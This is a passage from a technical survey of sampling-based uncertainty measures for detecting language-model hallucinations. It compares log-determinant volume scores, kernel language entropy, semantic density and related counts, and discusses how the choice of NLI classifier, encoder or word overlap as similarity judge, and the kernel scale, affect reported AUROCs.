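where $J$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates. They call the matrix $Z^\top JZ$ a covariance matrix, but a covariance would subtract the average answer from every answer. What they compute is closer to a table of inner products, as in Semantic Volume, except that the vectors keep their original lengths.

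Both groups justify the log-determinant as a differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. For a Gaussian, it equals half the log-determinant of the covariance plus a constant. Li and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption and found a good fit for 71% of their questions. A Gaussian never produces the same point twice, so the assumption fails when answers repeat. They also present SE as a special case of their measure, but their theorems concern differential entropy, and none constructs a matrix whose log-determinant equals SE, as the proofs for KLE and SNNE do.

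### How the volume scores did in their own tests

Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 0.5 from three base models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters (LLaMA and OPT, from 2022 and 2023). Averaged over the models, with answers labeled by word overlap, the AUROCs are:

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
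| Mean word overlap between samples | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The average lead over word overlap is 0.02, or 0.04 when the labels come from the embedding similarity between the answer and the reference. Each score does relatively better under labels of its own kind, so a fair estimate probably lies between the two. The comparison doesn't include SE. Chen and colleagues also found that middle layers work much better than the earliest or last layers, and that the last token works better than an average over tokens. The AUROC stopped improving beyond about 15 samples.

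Feature clipping, introduced with EigenScore, is meant to help detect errors that a model repeats consistently. It cuts off unusually large or small activations in the next-to-last layer while the model writes, on the theory that extreme values make models overconfident. The limits for each neuron are the top and bottom 0.2% of its values over 3,000 recent tokens. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests and word overlap's by 0.009 to 0.018. These gains are too small to suggest that clipping exposes many consistent errors.

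In the experiments of Nguyen, Gupta and Le, EigenScore averaged only 0.636 over the three models on which it could be computed, far below every embedding score. But they describe EigenScore as the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance, which is a mean squared distance and not a log-determinant, so it is hard to say which of the two scores did poorly. They also sampled at temperature 1, and Chen and colleagues had found that performance drops sharply above that value.

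Li and colleagues drew 20 answers per question from Llama 3.2 1B on a TriviaQA subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Semantic Volume had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for mean word overlap. On SQuAD, with 15 answers per question, the AUROCs were 0.688, 0.649 and 0.624, in the same order. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, Semantic Volume stayed at 0.797 but word overlap rose to 0.787, so the gap between them shrank from 0.064 to 0.010. Computing the embeddings for 5,000 questions took about three minutes on one graphics card.

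Semantic Volume was also tested on detecting ambiguous questions, a task that the spectral split of KLE also addresses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 expanded paraphrases of each question, and a high volume meant that the paraphrases had filled in different contexts. On CLAMBER, a benchmark where half of the questions are ambiguous, Semantic Volume had an F1 score of 0.691 and an accuracy of 58%, the best of the methods compared. But a rule that calls every question ambiguous would get an F1 of 0.667 there, so the result is barely useful. On AmbigQA the F1 was 0.676.

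### Enclosing the answers more tightly

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, measure a different volume. They use archetypal analysis, which finds a few extreme points (archetypes) whose mixtures reproduce all the answers as closely as possible. Their score, Geometric Volume, is the logarithm of the volume enclosed by the archetypes, divided by the number of dimensions. The differential entropy of a distribution confined to a region is at most the logarithm of the region's volume, and equals it when the distribution is uniform. The score is therefore an upper bound on the entropy if the archetypes enclose everything the model might answer.

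With three archetypes on "Paris", "near Paris" and "Oslo", set A fills a triangle of area 0.44. Set B, with corners at "Paris", "Rome" and "Oslo", fills one of area 0.87. The area depends only on the corners, so seven answers of "Paris", one of "Rome" and two of "Oslo" would enclose the same triangle as an even split, if the archetypes landed on the three cities. If the model gives only two different answers, three archetypes enclose no area. Phillips and colleagues also add a small constant inside the logarithm.

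The Geometric Volume paper presents its bound as tighter than that of Semantic Volume. A triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent has $1/m!$ of the volume of the parallelepiped built on the same edges, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. This fraction is 1/6 in three dimensions and less than 1/300,000 in nine. But if $m$ is the same for every question, the factor shifts every log-volume by the same amount and can't affect AUROC. A more relevant difference is that Geometric Volume measures edges from one archetype to another, while Semantic Volume measures every vector from the origin, so moving all the points together leaves Geometric Volume unchanged.

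A companion score, Geometric Suspicion, measures how atypical each answer is of the batch, and the system returns the most typical one. Phillips and colleagues tested both scores on general and medical questions. They report results comparable to or better than those of earlier methods on short answers, with the clearest gains on the medical sets.

### One similarity matrix, three ways to summarize it

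SEU, KLE and the log-determinant can all start from the same matrix of cosines. SEU averages its entries. KLE divides the matrix by $n$ and adds up $-\lambda\log\lambda$ over the eigenvalues, and the log-determinant adds up $\log\lambda$. The table applies them to ten answers with unit vectors, leaving out the heat kernel and the projection step. Each score is rescaled so that ten identical answers get 0 and ten perpendicular ones get 1:

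| Ten answers | SEU | KLE | Log-determinant, constant 0.001 | Log-determinant, constant $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine identical, one unrelated | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Two unrelated groups of five | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Seven identical, three unrelated single answers | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Ten paraphrases, every pair at cosine 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

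One outlier changes SEU more than it changes the other measures, because it takes part in nine of the 45 pairs. An even split changes SEU nearly three times as much as one outlier does, but the log-determinant barely distinguishes the two cases. Both fill two directions and leave eight empty, and each empty direction contributes the same $\log\epsilon$ however the answers divide over the other two. The log-determinant therefore depends mostly on how many different vectors there are. KLE lies in between, since $-\lambda\log\lambda$ is small for an eigenvalue near 0.

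The last row is the most worrying for the volume scores. Ten paraphrases of one answer get a far higher score than five answers of "Paris" and five of "Oslo", because slight differences in wording are enough to spread the vectors in every direction. This hardly matters for one-word answers, because a model that knows the answer repeats it exactly, so counting different vectors works well, as SNNE does at a small $\tau$. It should matter a lot for sentences. The published tests of Semantic Volume use questions with short answers, and none of these papers separates the questions whose samples repeat exactly from the rest.

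Eigenvalues also carry no information about sign. Two opposed vectors have the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 2 and 0, the same as for two identical vectors. KLE on such a matrix is 0, and the log-determinant is as low as it can be, but SEU is 2, its maximum. An answer-level score that averages the squares of an answer's cosines has the same defect, since $(-1)^2=1$ counts as full agreement. If five answers point one way and five the opposite way, each would get a perfect confidence of 1, while the plain average of its cosines with the other nine is −0.11. Real encoders rarely place two answers to one question in opposite directions. But in the idealized space of semantic density, where contradictory answers have opposite vectors, squaring the cosines would turn every contradiction into agreement.

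No derivation determines how much weight each eigenvalue should get. One could avoid choosing the weights by training a small classifier to predict errors from all the eigenvalues. The classifier needs labeled answers, which the other scores don't, and the weights it learns on one-word answers may be wrong for sentences. It also can't recover the sign, because the eigenvalues don't preserve it.

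## Choosing the similarity judge, the kernel and its scale

KLE, semantic density, SNNE and most of the embedding scores compare the sampled answers in pairs, so they need a judge, a method for scoring how similar two answers are. The usual choices are an NLI classifier, a text encoder and word overlap. If the judge misses a disagreement, the formula for spread can't recover it. KLE also needs a kernel and a scale.

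### What the judges compare

Of the three judges, only the NLI classifier has a label for contradiction and gives a separate result for each direction. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) groups judges by the structure they produce. Two-way entailment gives clusters, graded NLI scores give a weighted graph, and embeddings give points with distances between them.

Encoders and word overlap take far less computation than a classifier, which must be run on every pair of answers, but word overlap doesn't count synonyms as matches.

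The judges also differ in how they can use the question. The classifier gets the question in front of each answer. Qiu and Miikkulainen point out that an encoder can only embed the question and answer together as one text, and can't embed the answer in the context of the question.

Putting the question before each answer raises the similarity of every pair. The effect is easy to calculate for word overlap. "Paris" and "Oslo" have a ROUGE-L of 0, but "Where was the meeting? Paris" and "Where was the meeting? Oslo" share four words out of five and score 0.8. With a 19-word question, they would score 0.95. The model would therefore look more certain on a long question than on a short one, even if it is guessing on both. Cosines probably shift in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the encoder.

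### Answers that entailment keeps apart

Grewal and colleagues give three pairs of answers that DeBERTa doesn't accept as entailing each other in both directions, along with the cosine of their Sentence-BERT embeddings:

| Topic | One answer | Another answer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | The mitochondria produce energy for the cells. | Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body. | 0.974 |
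| Heating ice | Heating ice will eventually boil after becoming water. | When ice is heated, it melts into water before boiling. | 0.893 |
| Mammals | Mammals are warm-blooded and have hair or fur. | All mammals (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair. | 0.927 |

Semantic entropy would put the answers of each pair in different clusters, although a reader would accept both as the same answer.

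The classifier isn't clearly wrong here. "Hair or fur" doesn't strictly entail "hair", and Grewal and colleagues attribute the mitochondria result to the extra words "in the body", which make the second answer less general. The problem comes from requiring entailment in both directions. KLE's graph still connects a pair strongly if one answer entails the other and the reverse is neutral, so it avoids part of this problem with the same judge.

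Three selected examples don't show how often this happens. Hoche and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured a low average NLI similarity between correct answers of very different lengths.

Grading doesn't always help, either. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) gives an example where the question is how many students became heroes. One answer is "These three became heroes" and the other lists three names. Both answers show that there were three students, but their NLI similarity is 0.015. They also share no words, so their Jaccard index is 0.

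### Contradictions that embeddings put close together

A cosine of 0.89 between two paraphrases means little unless contradictory answers score lower, and often they don't. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits software that treats two texts as equivalent if the cosine between their embeddings is above a fixed cutoff. One such system, which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing, flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" for participants who report chest tightness, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.961. That is higher than the cosines for two of the three paraphrases above, although the encoders are different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

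The cutoff was 0.60, far too low, since all 56 edits scored between 0.83 and 1.00. But raising it wouldn't have helped much, because the 15 faithful rewordings scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The AUROC here is the probability that an edit that changes the meaning gets a lower cosine than a faithful rewording. Frias reports it by type of edit for two sets of texts, the second of which came from a separate writing session:

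| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

A value below 0.5 means the encoder usually rates the changed meaning as closer than the faithful rewording. The row for changed quantities is the most relevant to checking sampled answers, because many factual questions ask for a number or a date.

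Frias argues that cosine mostly measures how much the wording changed. Reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it faithfully replaces most of the words. In his texts, a reversal had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, and a full paraphrase about 0.06. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best of nine encoder configurations had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Good encoders therefore capture the difference in meaning, but a larger difference in wording can hide it.

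A wrong sampled answer should often share more words with a correct one than a correct rewording does. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about a launch date with "The service launched on 1 October 1998". The wrong answer "The service launched on 2 October 1998" shares six of its seven words and has a ROUGE-L of 0.86, while the correct rewording "1 October 1998 was the launch date" has only 0.43. Word overlap therefore ranks the wrong answer as more similar, and an encoder that mostly tracks wording may do the same. The risk should be smaller for answers of one or two words, where changing the date changes most of the text. That may be why embeddings did well in the tests of Grewal and colleagues, whose prompts asked for brief answers.

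Other measurements point the same way, though most of them concern negation:

- *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about research grants with a version that changes "may be" to "may very well be". The cosine is 0.96 with an encoder called SONAR. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98.
- In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every encoder gave negated sentences and antonyms a higher average cosine than pairs that human experts had rated highly similar. The sample was too small for a significance test.
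- *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5 rated the negation of a reference answer as almost as close to it as the model's own conclusion.
- *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) covers 60 encoders and compares swapping in a synonym with negating the sentence. For most models in one group, the negated sentence scored higher. In another group, a very small model was the only one with this problem, so the choice of encoder matters.

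The HEROS paper also notes that a high similarity between a sentence and its negation is reasonable, since both are about the same thing. That suits a search engine but is a problem for an uncertainty score, which depends on whether two answers agree. For swapped names, Frias cites earlier work on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but can differ in meaning. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so their Jaccard index is 1. Models failed on such pairs until they had trained on them.

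Training can help a sentence encoder distinguish a sentence from its negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) presents NegMPNet, a sentence encoder further trained on negated sentences. The cosine similarities between its embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human ratings on a test set that includes negations. But training on negation doesn't necessarily help an encoder distinguish different dates or quantities.

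Switching to an NLI model isn't a guaranteed fix either. In Frias's tests, an NLI model had an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of texts and 0.53 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71) on the second. His texts are instructions, not answers to questions, and he had few of them (40 faithful and altered texts in the second set) and only one annotator. His results show that these failures happen in deployed systems, but the exact rates probably won't carry over.

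### One set of NLI values in KLE and semantic density

KLE and semantic density both use DeBERTa-large-mnli to judge similarity, and both count entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. They therefore differ mainly in how they combine the judgments. If the classifier treats two different years as equivalent answers, the error affects both scores.

For a single pair, KLE differs from semantic density only in rounding the classifier's output to the most likely class. Suppose the classifier gives a pair probabilities of 0.50 for entailment, 0.45 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction in both directions. The similarity in semantic density is 0.725, and KLE's edge weight is 2, the maximum. If the entailment and neutral probabilities swap, the similarity falls only to 0.70, but the edge weight drops to 1.

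Benchmarks often use the same classifier for every measure. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it for semantic entropy, KLE, semantic density and the degree score, with ten samples at temperature 1. This compares the formulas fairly, but it can't show how much a better judge would improve any of them.

The similarity value assigned to a neutral label deserves more attention than it gets, because the label can mean either that one answer adds a compatible detail to the other or that the two are unrelated. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, define a separate similarity table for each of the three labels. The entailment table gives a clearly neutral pair 0, while subtracting the contradiction table from 1 gives the same pair 1. KLE and semantic density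 give it 0.5.

The score given to neutral pairs has a large effect. Ten mutually neutral answers have a KLE of 1.30 at the default scale. If neutral counted as 0.25, they would have 2.10, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten answers that all contradict each other. Semantic density gets its 0.5 from the geometry of perpendicular vectors, but Nikitin and colleagues set it without deriving it, and they don't include other values in the design choices they compare. Giving neutral pairs full credit would suit a question where the answers differ in detail, but would be wrong for one where the model sometimes answers "I don't know".

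### Word overlap against neural judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested all three judges in SNNE, on summaries and translations by Phi-3-mini. The NLI model was the DeBERTa classifier that semantic entropy uses for clustering. The encoder was a 7-billion-parameter model that ranked first on MTEB, a standard benchmark for encoders, and was larger than Phi-3-mini itself. The PRR values, with a reported variation of 0.01 to 0.02, are:

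| Task and grading | Encoder | NLI model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, graded by ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Summaries, graded by BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Translations, graded by ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Translations, graded by BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Word overlap is clearly best on summaries and about as good as the encoder on translations, so Nguyen and colleagues made ROUGE-L the default.

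This could be an artifact, because two of the four rows use ROUGE-L both to compare the samples and to grade the output. If a text has one obvious phrasing, the samples will share words with each other and the graded output will share words with the reference. The score and the grade then both depend on how conventional the wording is.

The BERTScore rows partly address this objection. BERTScore gives credit for paraphrases, yet word overlap's lead on summaries is larger under that grade, 0.07 against 0.04. So the result doesn't depend on using the same formula for the similarity judge and the grade. But BERTScore isn't independent of wording either, since it matches texts word by word and identical words usually match best. A summary that gets one number wrong would keep most of its credit under both grades. The results therefore show that word overlap predicts how closely a summary resembles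 its reference. Testing whether it predicts factual errors would require labeling the facts in each summary.

A second explanation would make the result real. Most one-sentence summaries of an article add or omit some detail, so a classifier would find few of them equivalent, and entailment probabilities would be low for both nearly identical and quite different pairs. ROUGE-L still varies among these pairs. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that shared words are a good sign of similar meaning when outputs are long.

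This comparison doesn't cover question answering, where the evidence on word overlap is contradictory. LexSim and SNNE both use word overlap, but on Phi-3-mini LexSim did worse than discrete semantic entropy and SNNE did better.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), which describes the CoCoA scores, compares ROUGE-L and an NLI model with AlignScore, a model that rates factual consistency, and with a cross-encoder. The cross-encoder reads both texts together, as an NLI classifier does, but returns a single similarity score. The paper makes the cross-encoder its default but advises choosing the judge separately for each task. The cross-encoder takes about as much computation as an NLI classifier because it needs a pass for every pair of texts.

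### Embeddings and NLI on soccer videos

*VideoHEDGE* (Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an encoder with an NLI classifier. Three 7-billion-parameter models answered questions about short soccer clips. Some tasks asked for the main event in the clip, such as a corner kick, and others asked a specific question about the clip. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference.

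They clustered the sampled answers either by two-way entailment, using a DeBERTa classifier, or by the cosine of embeddings from MiniLM, a small encoder. Both methods produce hard partitions, so the experiment tests the judge and not graded similarity. Their best uncertainty score was VASE, a variant of semantic entropy that also uses the model's answers to distorted copies of the clip. Its AUROCs were:

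| Model | Events, embeddings | Events, NLI | Questions, embeddings | Questions, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.470 | 0.577 | 0.624 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.644 | 0.621 | 0.587 | 0.640 |
| SoccerChat (tuned on soccer) | 0.654 | 0.635 | 0.623 | 0.631 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that embeddings match NLI. NLI is ahead on average, 0.62 to 0.60, but nearly all of that gap comes from Qwen2-VL on events and Qwen2.5-VL on questions. With plain semantic entropy, the averages are 0.55 and 0.54, which are too close to chance to tell us much about the judge. It is fair to read these results as showing no clear difference, but saying the two are equally good goes slightly beyond the data.

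The embeddings also had some advantage because Gautam and colleagues chose the cosine threshold for clustering that gave semantic entropy its best results on the question task. The entailment labels needed no such tuning. Someone without labeled answers would have to guess the threshold, and Frias's results suggest that a guess may not work. In his tests, the best threshold for a given encoder shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on whether the texts shared many words or few.

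The difference in running time is much clearer. Clustering by embeddings took 12 to 135 seconds, while NLI took more than 1,000 seconds and 3.8 GB of graphics memory at nine distortions. Nine answers to the clean clip, nine to distorted copies and one baseline answer make 19 texts. Comparing every pair in both directions takes 342 passes through the NLI classifier, while embedding them takes 19 passes through the encoder. The difference matters much less with only ten answers.

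### Which kernel

Nikitin and colleagues compared several ways to build the KLE kernel, summarizing 48 experiments. (That is probably their 60 scenarios without the arithmetic questions, where they didn't tune the parameters.) They varied these choices:

- a heat kernel or a Matérn kernel,
- edge weights from the classifier's labels or from its probabilities,
- a graph over the answers or over clusters of them,
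- the similarity kernel alone, or combined by a weighted sum or a product with a kernel that holds the cluster probabilities.

Every variant beat semantic entropy. The best variant overall, a heat kernel over individual answers with edge weights from the labels, was also one of the simplest.

Surprisingly, probabilities didn't improve on labels, even though rounding them to labels discards information. One possible reason is that the classifier is usually confident, so rounding rarely changes much. Another is that its probabilities measure uncertainty about the label, not similarity, so the discarded information may have been of little use.

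The exception is base models, where adding the cluster probabilities helps.

### Setting the scale without labels

The scale $t$ in the heat kernel $e^{-tL}$ determines how far similarity spreads through the graph of answers. To choose it without labeled answers, Nikitin and colleagues use entropy convergence plots. They start with a fixed number of nodes and no edges, add edges either at random or by completing one node's connections at a time, and plot the von Neumann entropy against the number of edges. If $t$ is large, the entropy drops to almost 0 after a few edges, and the score can no longer distinguish a loosely connected set of answers from a unanimous one. They discard those values and choose from the rest, with $t=0.3$ as the default.

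The plots use no answers from a language model, so nothing in them can overfit to a dataset. They only rule out large values, however. A very small $t$ passes the test because its entropy never collapses, but it has the opposite problem, which shows up when one works out the entropy of ten answers by hand:

| Ten answers | $t=0.1$ | $t=0.3$ | $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 1.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
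| Nine agree, one contradicts them | 2.01 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Two groups of five that contradict each other | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| All neutral to each other | 2.23 | 1.30 | 0.004 |
| All contradict each other | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

At $t=0.1$, complete agreement scores 1.90 out of a maximum of 2.30, so every possible set of answers scores within that narrow range. At $t=1$, ten neutral answers score almost the same as ten identical ones.

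A narrow band of scores doesn't by itself affect AUROC, but changing $t$ also changes their order. At $t=0.1$, ten neutral answers rank as more uncertain than an even split between two contradictory answers. At $t=0.3$ they rank as slightly less uncertain than the split, and at $t=1$ they rank as more certain than nine answers that agree and one that doesn't. If neutral answers mostly differ in detail, 0.3 is better than 0.1, because the even split should rank as more uncertain when at most half of its answers can be right. If neutral answers are mostly unrelated claims, a smaller $t$ gives the better order.

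The right $t$ also depends on the number of samples, because heat spreads faster when every answer has more neighbors. At $t=0.3$, ten neutral answers have an entropy of 1.30, while twenty have an entropy of 0.32. Drawing more samples therefore requires a lower $t$, or neutral answers will start to score as if they agreed.

Other scale parameters vary in importance. SNNE's $\tau$ has little effect, but Walha and colleagues raised the $\gamma$ of their embedding kernel a hundredfold for one dataset.

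### What to fix, tune and check

The number of samples and the sampling temperature should stay the same for every question, since KLE and SNNE scores from different sample sizes aren't comparable. With ten answers, leaving KLE at $t=0.3$ and SNNE at $\tau=1$ is reasonable, since tuning gained little for either. The NLI classifier should get the question in front of each answer. Word overlap works better without the question, and an encoder is worth trying both with and without it.

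Labeled questions are more useful for choosing the judge than for tuning the scale. Changing the judge moved SNNE's PRR on summaries by up to 0.08, while changing $\tau$ moved it by 0.002. An encoder is the natural first choice when there are many samples, and an NLI classifier is the natural first choice for sentence-length answers where a single name or date decides whether the answer is right. For purely numerical answers, parsing the numbers and comparing them directly is safer.

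Any judge can be checked in about an hour on a few dozen pairs of real sampled answers. Half of the pairs should differ in one name, date or quantity, and the rest should be correct rewordings that use different words. If the judge rates the first half as more similar, no kernel will fix the score. It helps if the pairs come from more than one person or source. Frias combined cosine with word overlap to correct for differences in wording, and the combination's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 75% on his own texts but 53% on the texts from the separate writing session.

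## Does graded similarity detect errors better than clusters do?

Most comparisons so far come from the people who proposed the winning measure, and their results don't always hold up when another team runs the test. KLE is the clearest case. Nikitin and colleagues found that heat-kernel KLE beat DSE in 77% of 60 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues tested the black-box version of KLE against SNNE on the same five question sets, and KLE never beat DSE. Averaged over the sets, KLE's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 across their six models, and DSE's ranged from 0.78 to 0.82.

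Both results could be correct, because the models wrote different kinds of answers. Nikitin and colleagues asked for a complete sentence. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, answers averaged two to five words for the three models whose answer lengths are known. KLE improves on DSE when pairs of answers fall between agreement and contradiction, such as a short sentence and a longer one that adds a date. Two-word answers produce few such pairs, so KLE has little advantage over clusters.

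The correctness labels also differ. Nikitin and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with the reference, while Nguyen and colleagues counted shared words, which marks some correct answers as wrong because of their phrasing. A classifier that compares meanings can't predict those labeling errors. Neither team tried the other's setup, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### A ranking that accounts for noise

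McCabe and colleagues compared KLE, SNNE and nine other scores under the same setup. They developed neither KLE nor SNNE, but they did propose two of the other scores. They sampled ten answers at temperature 1 from each of five instruction-tuned models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, asking for one sentence with the same prompt as Nikitin and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each low-temperature answer agreed with the reference, and answers rated above 70 out of 100 counted as correct. They used the default settings for KLE ($t=0.3$) and SNNE (ROUGE-L with $\tau=1$).

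The questions came from HotpotQA (which requires facts from several documents), SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ, and POTATO, a set of 131 questions that each have several right answers. According to the main text, the error-detection test used all four datasets, but the appendix with the AUROCs mentions three, so the ranking is based on either 15 or 20 combinations of model and dataset.

To combine these results, McCabe and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each method $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

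$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\beta_i}{\beta_i+\beta_j}.$$

So a method with strength 3 should beat a method with strength 1 three times out of four. The strengths are fitted to make the observed wins as likely as possible.

To give tiny leads less weight than a plain win rate does, they treated each AUROC as a normal distribution whose width comes from its confidence interval. For every two methods and every combination of model and dataset, they drew 100 pairs of values and gave the win to the higher one. Suppose two methods have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.78, each with a standard error of 0.015. The better one then wins about 83 of the 100 draws. With a lead of only 0.001, it wins about 52. The resulting 95% intervals for the ranks are:

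| Score | Rank | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| KLE | 1–3 | Answers, by NLI labels |
| UEigV (a graded count of meanings) | 1–3 | Answers, by NLI probabilities |
| Hybrid count of meanings | 1–4 | Clusters, combined with UEigV |
| Entropy over strings | 3–4 | Nothing; uses token probabilities |
| DSE corrected by the hybrid count | 4–5 | Clusters, combined with UEigV |
| SNNE | 6 | Answers, by word overlap |
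| SE, DSE, DSE with the Chao-Shen correction, number of clusters, Good-Turing count | 7–11 | Clusters |

Every score that uses graded similarity ranks above every score that uses only clusters. This is the best independent evidence for graded similarity, because all the methods were tested on the same answers and labels.

Entropy over strings ranks surprisingly high here, above both SE and SNNE, although Farquhar and colleagues found it much worse than SE. Some of the differences in this ranking are therefore unrelated to how well a score compares meanings.

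The intervals are also probably too narrow. The 100 draws for one combination all come from the same two AUROCs, so they add no data, but the description suggests that the interval formula counts each draw as a separate match. If it does, a rank of exactly 6 for SNNE is more precise than 15 or 20 combinations can support. However, drawing the two AUROCs independently makes a real lead look less certain than it is, because methods tested on the same questions tend to do well or badly together.

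KLE's lead over SNNE is also hard to attribute to the formula, because KLE measured similarity with an NLI model and SNNE used word overlap.

### Why a count of meanings can match a kernel

The simplest count is the number of clusters, $k$, which is too low when ten samples miss some of the rarer meanings. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. The Good-Turing method, which they use for this, looks at the number of clusters with only one member, $f_1$. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that nobody has seen. The estimated number of meanings is

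$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

With a strict judge, sets A and B each have four answers in three clusters, two of which contain a single answer, so the estimate for both is $3\times4/(4-2)=6$. If every answer is alone in its cluster, the formula divides by zero.

UEigV, which Lin and colleagues introduced, needs no clusters. Let $w_{ij}$ be the average of the two entailment probabilities between answers $i$ and $j$, with 1 for an answer and itself, and let $d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}$ be the total similarity of answer $i$. UEigV adds up the positive eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $w_{ij}/\sqrt{d_id_j}$. If no eigenvalue is negative, their sum equals the sum of the diagonal, so

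$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d_i}.$$

Each answer adds to UEigV one divided by its total similarity to all the answers, itself included. A cluster of $m$ identical answers contributes $m\times\frac1m=1$, so for a hard partition UEigV equals the number of clusters. For set A, the total similarities are 2.8, 2.8, 2.6 and 1, so UEigV is 2.1, compared with 3 for set B.

KLE is also a count of this kind. The exponential of an entropy is an effective number of possibilities, since ten equally likely meanings have an entropy of $\log 10$. Taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the questions, so it doesn't affect AUROC. With KLE computed directly from the similarity tables, the effective numbers are:

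| | Clusters | Good-Turing count | UEigV | Exponential of KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 3 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Set B | 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

UEigV and KLE nearly agree, so it makes sense that they share the top ranks. They differ mainly on neutral pairs, which get almost no credit in UEigV and half credit in KLE. The half credit changes KLE's scores a lot but has no clear benefit in the ranking.

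The hybrid count is the larger of the Good-Turing count and UEigV. If every answer is in its own cluster, clustering no longer gives information, so the hybrid count uses only UEigV, which is based on graded similarity. The Good-Turing count alone ranks no better than the plain number of clusters, so correcting for unseen meanings doesn't seem to help by itself. The hybrid count probably ranks high because of UEigV.

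The corrected entropies show the same pattern. The Chao-Shen correction adjusts each cluster's share for the meanings that the sample probably missed. McCabe and colleagues found that it came closer than plain DSE to the SE from 100 samples in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ with Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 1.06. But a more accurate estimate of the entropy is not necessarily a better error detector, since the corrected entropy still ranks with plain DSE at detecting errors. Replacing the Good-Turing count with the hybrid count reduces the mean squared error further, to 0.80, and raises the rank to 4–5.

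### The same baseline at 0.68 and at 0.78

Papers usually report how far a new measure leads SE. These leads are hard to compare between papers, because SE itself gets very different scores on the same question set. On TriviaQA, the largest gap is between the semantic density paper and the KLE paper:

| | Qiu and Miikkulainen | Nikitin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of SE on TriviaQA | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.77 and 0.79 |
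| Sampled answers | Ten from diverse beam search, without duplicates | Ten random samples |
| Answers marked right or wrong | Every distinct sampled answer | One low-temperature answer |
| Rule for a right answer | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Judgement of Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Models | Seven base models | Two largest instruction-tuned models |

Removing duplicates discards information that SE uses. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and a contradictory one with probability 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33. Ten random samples would include about nine copies of the likelier answer. Without duplicates, one copy of each answer remains, and only the likelihoods can show which is more probable. But SE normalizes the likelihoods by length, which brings them closer together. If the answers have four tokens and differ only in the last one, their normalized weights are 0.63 and 0.37, and the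 entropy is 0.66. An even split would give 0.69, so the SE score barely reflects the model's 90% preference for one answer.

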